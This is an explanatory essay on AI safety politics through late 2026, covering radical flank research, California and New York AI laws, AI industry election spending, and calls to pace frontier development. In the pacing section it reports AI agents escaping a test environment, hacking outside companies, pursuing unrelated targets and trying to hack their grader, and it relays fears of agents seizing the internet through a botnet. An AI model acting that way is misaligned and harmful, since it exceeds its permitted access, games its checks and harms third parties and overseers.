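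Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned in 2025 that a popular movement would link serious safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Some campaigners expect instead that their demands will make other safety groups look reasonable.

### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines it as the good or bad effect a radical group's actions have on the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. He first studied it in the American civil rights movement, and concluded in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* that the radicals had helped the moderates.

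Haines arranged seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and tracked their income from outside supporters, such as foundations, churches, companies and the government, from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and another radical group fell. Haines inferred that white donors had chosen the moderates because the radicals alarmed them. He thought lawmakers had responded similarly when they passed major civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, which met the moderates' old demands.

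Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, notes that 46% of Haines's income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also left out the finances of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although his argument relies on the fear they caused. Even with complete figures, the cause would be uncertain, since donors might have given more to moderates simply because civil rights had become a national issue.

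An experiment can separate these causes. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and another on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about an activist group whose aims and methods the researchers varied separately, making each either moderate or radical. In the climate study, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The moderate methods were marches and public teaching, while the radical methods included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

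The table shows participants' average ratings of the second group. The first figure in each cell is the rating when the other group used moderate methods, and the second is the rating when it used radical ones.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its methods seemed | 2.28 → 2.15 | 19.1 → 14.9 |
| Identification with the group | 4.09 → 4.44 | 53.8 → 59.0 |
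| Support for the group | 5.01 → 5.25 | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | 48.9 → 53.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant but small. The gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Radical methods also reduced support for the radical group far more than they raised support for the moderates. In the animal rights study, the radical group lost 0.95 points and the moderates gained 0.24. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either study.

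Simpson and colleagues suggest that the contrast made the moderates look less extreme, so participants identified with them more. They also warn that their design may favour this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time between the readings, bad impressions of the first group might have spread to the second.

Later studies give some support. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, radicals increased support for the moderates, but in an American one with 455, they instead lowered support for themselves. For *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab surveyed the same Britons before and after climate activists blocked a motorway for a week, and found more support for moderate climate organisations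 afterwards. That survey had no comparison group, so other news could explain some of the change. But in six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

### Whether the effect applies to AI

PauseAI and MIRI have radical aims but mostly use ordinary methods, such as permitted protests, books and meetings with politicians. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical aims did not help moderate groups, so PauseAI and MIRI probably do little to help moderates in this way. Stop AI's illegal protests are closer to the radical methods in the experiments, but they are still far milder than throwing stones. The experiments also can't show what would happen if PauseAI did not exist, because participants always read about another activist group before the moderate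 one.

For the effect to work, the public must also be able to tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab thinks it may work best in large movements with clearly distinct factions, like the climate movement. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and share some former members, and few people have heard of either. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly reverse, when opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals belong together. Critics who blame a firebombing on everyone who warns of extinction are trying to persuade the public of this.

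Safety researchers who work with labs also differ from the moderates in these studies in that they mainly need to persuade executives, not the public. An executive who fears a ban might be more willing to listen to someone who offers a cheaper precaution. Haines's account of the civil rights laws makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI companies. The executive might equally decide that everyone worried about extinction is a political enemy.

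There seems to be no published experiment on radical flanks in AI activism, though a few studies examine what would make people act. In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk mobilised people least. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) and concluded that making AI a political issue makes it less likely to mobilise people. Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI weapons that act without human control, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*.

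These results are discouraging for a movement built around the risk of extinction, but a survey can't show how opinion would change in a crisis. *Go Mobilize* compares AI protests with the European campaign against genetically modified crops, which also began with small protests that attracted a lot of press coverage. A few alarming events then changed public opinion quickly and helped bring stricter rules. If something similar happens with AI, politicians may look for people who already have proposals, which will include both the campaigners and the labs' safety staff.

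## The fight over AI laws and election money

The factions have fought hardest in public over legislation, because only a law can bind every lab at once. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Two years later, television ads in a Manhattan election were full of the same argument.

### SB 1047

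The final bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, follow it and pay for yearly outside audits. They would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a developer broke the rules and a disaster followed, the state could have sued.

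Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had no product to protect, wrote that the bill still had "substantial problems" after Wiener amended it.

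Anthropic changed its position on the bill. At first, it offered support only if the bill was amended. The bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue detailed guidance, and would have let the state punish companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought nobody knew enough about good safety practice to write such rules. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, tell the public the truth about them, and face more liability if a poor plan led to a disaster.

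On 15 August Wiener removed the division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. Six days later Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He still disliked the mandatory audits, the requirement that cloud companies check their customers, and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

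A critic could accurately say that Anthropic had used its influence to weaken a law that would bind it, and a defender could accurately reply that its larger competitors opposed even the weaker version. The amendments also left a gap in deterrence, because liability after a disaster deters a company only if it expects to survive the disaster and pay. Amodei's letter suggested insurance rules as a further incentive, which might have filled part of that gap.

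The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Researchers did disagree about how well computing power predicts danger. But if small models are dangerous too, that is a better reason to widen the bill than to veto it, and the threshold had the advantage of sparing start-ups and universities.

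### Two narrower laws

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required such disclosures, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which originally would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

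| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

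Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A fine of $1 million is trivial for a frontier lab, so these laws depend mostly on publicity and on the companies' wish to avoid breaking the law.

Many investors and executives wanted Congress to override state AI laws. They argued that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). President Trump gave the same reason for his executive order against state AI laws. "We have to be unified. China is unified," he said at the signing (The Greek Courier, 2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so anyone who wanted one set of national rules still needed Congress, which gave them a reason to spend money on the 2026 elections.

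### OpenAI's subpoenas

While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI used its court battle with Elon Musk to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had campaigned for both of Wiener's bills. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while he was having dinner with his wife. When Calvin made this public in October, he said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He also accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics by suggesting that Musk controlled them.

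The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the names of the journalists, congressional offices and others the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and Kwon thought it fair to ask who was paying for such campaigns and whether Musk was coordinating them. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

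Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about money and about the lawsuit, which Encode had chosen to enter. If Calvin described the request correctly, it doesn't explain why OpenAI would need messages about a state bill. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. In either case, a group with a handful of employees has to find a lawyer and search its records, and other small groups could see that they might face similar demands if they criticised OpenAI.

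### The two election networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman. They modeled it on Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish unfriendly ones. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

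Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to oppose it. They want stronger safeguards and limits on AI chip exports. They oppose Congress overriding state laws unless it also passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Both networks could therefore accept a national law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what states may do until it exists.

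Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, said the hostility between them "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to WYSU (2026). But employees of both companies gave to Bores. An early count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 contributions to him from people at Anthropic, worth $186,000, and 21 from people at OpenAI, worth $57,500.

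In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. Newspapers, unaware of the restriction, assumed that the gift would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election at any level.

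The restriction matters less than it seems to, because tax rules generally require a nonprofit of this kind to spend less than half its money on election campaigns. Every dollar Anthropic gave for public education therefore raised the amount of other donors' money that Public First Action could legally spend on elections. Other donors did contribute. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and Jan Leike gave $100,000 to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy.

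Until Transformer's report, the confusion probably also helped Public First look equal to Leading the Future. A politician deciding whether to support an AI bill might have counted on help that Anthropic's money could not pay for.

On the other side, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Voters could not easily see who was paying for either campaign.

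### Alex Bores and the 12th district

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was one of many Democrats running for an open House seat in Manhattan. According to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), he was far from the front of the field, and the attention helped him. Bores (2026) told voters that if he won, other politicians would learn that they could survive the industry's spending. Three groups with technology money supported him: the Public First network, a super PAC called Dream NYC that began with a large gift from one Anthropic employee, and another super PAC created by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic.

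News reports gave totals for the race that differ by millions of dollars. Brown and colleagues published their figures six days before the vote, and Nguyen (2026) published hers on the day of the vote in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*. In the autumn, Sledge (2026) looked back on the race in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as did Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

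| Date of report | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Leading the Future and groups partly funded by Anthropic | More than $10 million | $7.6 million |
| 23 June | Leading the Future and all three of Bores's allies | $19.4 million | $8.15 million |
| 29 October | The two main networks only | About $13.2 million, if $8.1 million of the $21.3 million total was against him | |
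| 5 November | Leading the Future and Public First | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million |

The early figures are low because of timing. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows only $3.9 million in spending for Bores by 9 June, so most of Public First's money must have arrived in the last two weeks.

The later figures differ because they cover different groups. Dream NYC spent about $1.8 million, the gap between the October and November figures for Bores, so the November figure probably counts Dream NYC as part of Public First. Subtracting that $15 million from Nguyen's $19.4 million leaves about $4.4 million for Larsen's group. Nguyen's overall total of $27.83 million includes about $280,000 beyond these amounts, close to the $250,000 that Guardrails Alliance had promised to spend on Bores.

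Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as his opponents, but he lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). According to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), he told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

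Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. This is plausible, but a little-known candidate with $19.4 million of friendly advertising would probably have risen even without the attacks. Leading the Future can't claim much credit for the result either, because Lasher also had support from Manhattan's political establishment and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The group's spokespeople were silent about Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again, according to an article on the website of Encode AI.

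### The move to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two fifths of it on Bores. They were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated from federal filings that, by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in seats its candidates were almost certain to win.

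The main exception was South Carolina, where the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." By White's count, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. That count leaves out state races, lobbying and advertisements about issues rather than candidates. AI companies and their leaders had given far more, $180 million, to super PACs and other political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

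Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but many of the Republicans it backed had also lost. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and were on course for at least 258 House seats. A swing of that size would have defeated many of these candidates whatever their views on AI.

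Votes on data centres are better evidence of what people thought about the industry, because they didn't involve a candidate's party or personality. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democrats or their allies advertised about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and has an interest in a high count, but even a much lower count would be a big increase from the two such advertisements it found between 2020 and 2024.

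### What the money bought

The money bought few clear victories. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why a network's overall success rate can mislead. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Giving a little to a candidate who will win anyway improves a network's record without changing Congress. The same objection applies to Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. Sam Altman, whose company's president had paid for much of the campaign, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

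Winning elections may not have been the only aim. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the groups were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that it would attack anyone who promoted AI rules without the industry's agreement, while Public First was promising to defend them. The warning could work even if the targeted candidate won, as long as it discouraged other legislators. Nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write, but the visible cases suggest that pressure did not work. Lasher kept his position, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over his AI transparency bill, won a primary for the state senate.

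A donation to a candidate who is expected to win easily may also make that candidate more receptive to the donor later. The first test will come when the new Congress considers a federal AI law. People can then compare the votes of members who received money from either network with those of similar members who did not.

The surest effect of the spending was publicity. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", roughly the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted. It may not have elevated the issue far. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

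### Experts in front of voters

Unlike the rival scientists in Hull's theory, who depend on each other's research, voters don't depend on research from either side. They also choose candidates for many reasons besides AI, so a group that cares only about AI policy can run a campaign that never mentions it. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores had quit over that work, however, and one of the network's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir.

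The positions also became simpler. In his 2024 letter, Amodei listed the good and bad points of one bill and admitted he was unsure how they balanced. By 2026 reporters were describing a contest between people for and against regulation, though Leading the Future said it wanted some. The question behind Newsom's veto was whether computing power is a good guide to danger. Researchers could have made progress on it by testing small and large models, but political groups had no reason to run advertisements about it.

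Each side also gains allies for reasons that have little to do with its own. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices helps the people who want AI companies restrained, without endorsing their view that AI might escape human control. That support could disappear if prices fell, even though the danger would be the same. It would be a mistake for safety researchers to treat the November results as public agreement with their forecasts, or for executives to treat the anger over electricity as proof that the forecasts are only propaganda.

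Unlike voters, lawmakers have to agree on the text of a law, but they can do so without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects useful products can both support a rule that makes companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than SB 1047, but their disclosure rules can give people outside the labs some of the evidence that both sides have lacked.

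## The dispute over slowing AI development in late 2026

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic helped weaken it. Two years later the heads of both companies were asking for limits on how fast their own models could improve. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said each company should set its own speed. Supporters said the danger had grown, while some critics suspected the leading companies of trying to protect their lead.

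### The employees' letter

The dispute followed two disclosures by AI developers. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

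A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on tools and rules for controlling the speed of AI development as AI takes over more of that development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the tools ready in case slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They turned to the government because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

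*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the number soon reached 1,224. The signers included Amodei; Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

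Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The figures don't measure the views of employees who didn't sign, and signing was probably easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was on the list.

The letter's signers held different views on a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to slow down together to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A third signer from OpenAI opposed a stop. Mowshowitz thought the letter was vague on purpose, so that people could support the preparations without agreeing about the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the vagueness hid the danger. He wrote that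 if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

In a 4 September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws also urged the labs to work together on the pace of AI development. They wrote that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

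Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

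Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. He said Coxon was right that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if a competitor looked bad, but he had criticised OpenAI just as strongly.

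He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought the company's internal fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify continuing. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he and some colleagues feared, but not that Anthropic had broken its own rules. Hubinger, who had decided to stay, supported Coxon's account of those fears in his reply. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, though, and nobody has a reliable way to measure such a probability.

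David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The resignation did help people who wanted new rules, since the post had more than 115 million views within about a day. But a company that staged a resignation would be unlikely to have the employee call the company irresponsible just before it sold shares to the public.

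### Amodei's September essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also said this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

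His other reason was OpenAI's July incident, in which the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought similar failures could happen at any lab, and said less serious ones had happened at Anthropic.

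Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify them.

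He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models show many of these problems, and he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is convincing for alignment research but less so for laws and treaties, which also take years to prepare and which governments could have started on in 2023.

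### Pacing and pausing

A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition, while pacing slows development without stopping it. In Amodei's version of pacing, companies keep training models but must take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators check that they have done so. Altman made the same distinction, saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

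In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing and pacing AI development to driving. He likened a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) imagines a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop, because a slower car can still go over it.

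These comparisons depend on different beliefs about the danger. Pacing makes sense if researchers will notice problems in time to fix them, which is also the main argument for studying weaker systems inside a lab. If people might not recover from the first serious failure, pacing only postpones it unless they use the time to find a solution.

Supporters of pacing had not agreed on how to do it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls pausing a blunder and expects governments to try pacing soon, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve. As a result, opponents can attack measures that supporters never wanted, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual measure would bring.

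### Who would control the speed

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours. Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", and Hassabis said its direction was correct but the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) described what the main executives wanted. The table also includes the power to block training, which Amodei proposed in November.

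| Proposal | Supporters | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Amodei, Altman | The company, but outsiders could report what it did |
| Industry-funded standards body | Hassabis | The body's staff, who would design and run tests |
| Competitors test each other's models | Musk | Not specified, but rivals would see models early |
| Power to block training or release | Amodei | A government agency |
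| Broad representation of countries and fields | Satya Nadella | Not specified, but not the frontier labs alone |
| No coordination | Zuckerberg, Huang | Each company |

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They can discover problems that a company would prefer to hide, but they cannot stop a training run, and their independence depends on their contracts. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had begun work as embedded evaluators, and that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November that let it remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

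Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. He thought the industry would probably have to pay for it, because testing needs expensive computers and skilled staff. But a body that depends on the labs for money may hesitate to fail their models. Musk doubted that government officials understood AI well enough, and he preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model. Hull's work on rival biologists supports the idea that competitors are good at finding faults. But competing labs would also have a reason to exaggerate faults, since delaying one lab's model helps the others sell theirs.

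Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, as long as "a handful of entities" did not control the effort. He wanted other countries, businesses and academics to take part. This would make it harder for the frontier labs to write rules for themselves, but he did not say how such a large group would decide.

Zuckerberg argued that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe speed, partly because it could face "significant liability" for any harm. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. Customers do punish companies for unreliable products, and each company knows its own systems best. But the letter's signers, who included Zuckerberg's own chief scientist, described a different problem, in which a company that wants to be careful expects to lose to one that doesn't. The incentives Zuckerberg described don't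 solve that problem.

### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Biologists did not face this problem when they agreed on limits to genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

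Under US law, competitors can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement, so the subscribers will need more evidence than a series of similar statements. The suit may still discourage the private talks needed to set a shared limit on the pace of development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

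President Trump was hostile at first. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, in the week after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. It also cites polling in which 60% of American voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises to police themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It gave the government a role but no power to stop a company, so people who disagreed about slowing down could all sign. Meta, Nvidia and other companies later agreed to deadlines under it. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that by late October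 lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the executives.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they licensed would examine the models. Every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators.

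A fourth rule would limit recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. It could keep working with its older models, so research would slow but not stop. Finally, the government could block models that became more capable without matching improvements in safety. This power would cover training and internal use as well as release.

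Amodei had opposed the mandatory audits and early government intervention in SB 1047, so this is a large change. His stated reason, that AI has become more dangerous, could justify it. A critic could reply that Anthropic was also in a much stronger competitive position by then.

Anthropic took some smaller steps immediately. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It also postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pushed back its release schedule.

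*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of these measures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The project's model assumes that the legal wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or highly capable AI |
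|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two stages |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |

The pretraining delay has little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods and wanted longer ones. He thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so he doubts that an American slowdown is enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

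Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland and Amodei both worry about China, so they differ mainly over how much safety research one or two extra years would allow.

### Whether the plan favours the leading companies

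Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements impose fixed costs that large labs can afford but start-ups can't. A $1 million audit takes 0.1% of annual revenue at a company earning $1 billion, but 10% at one earning $10 million. Sacks added that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

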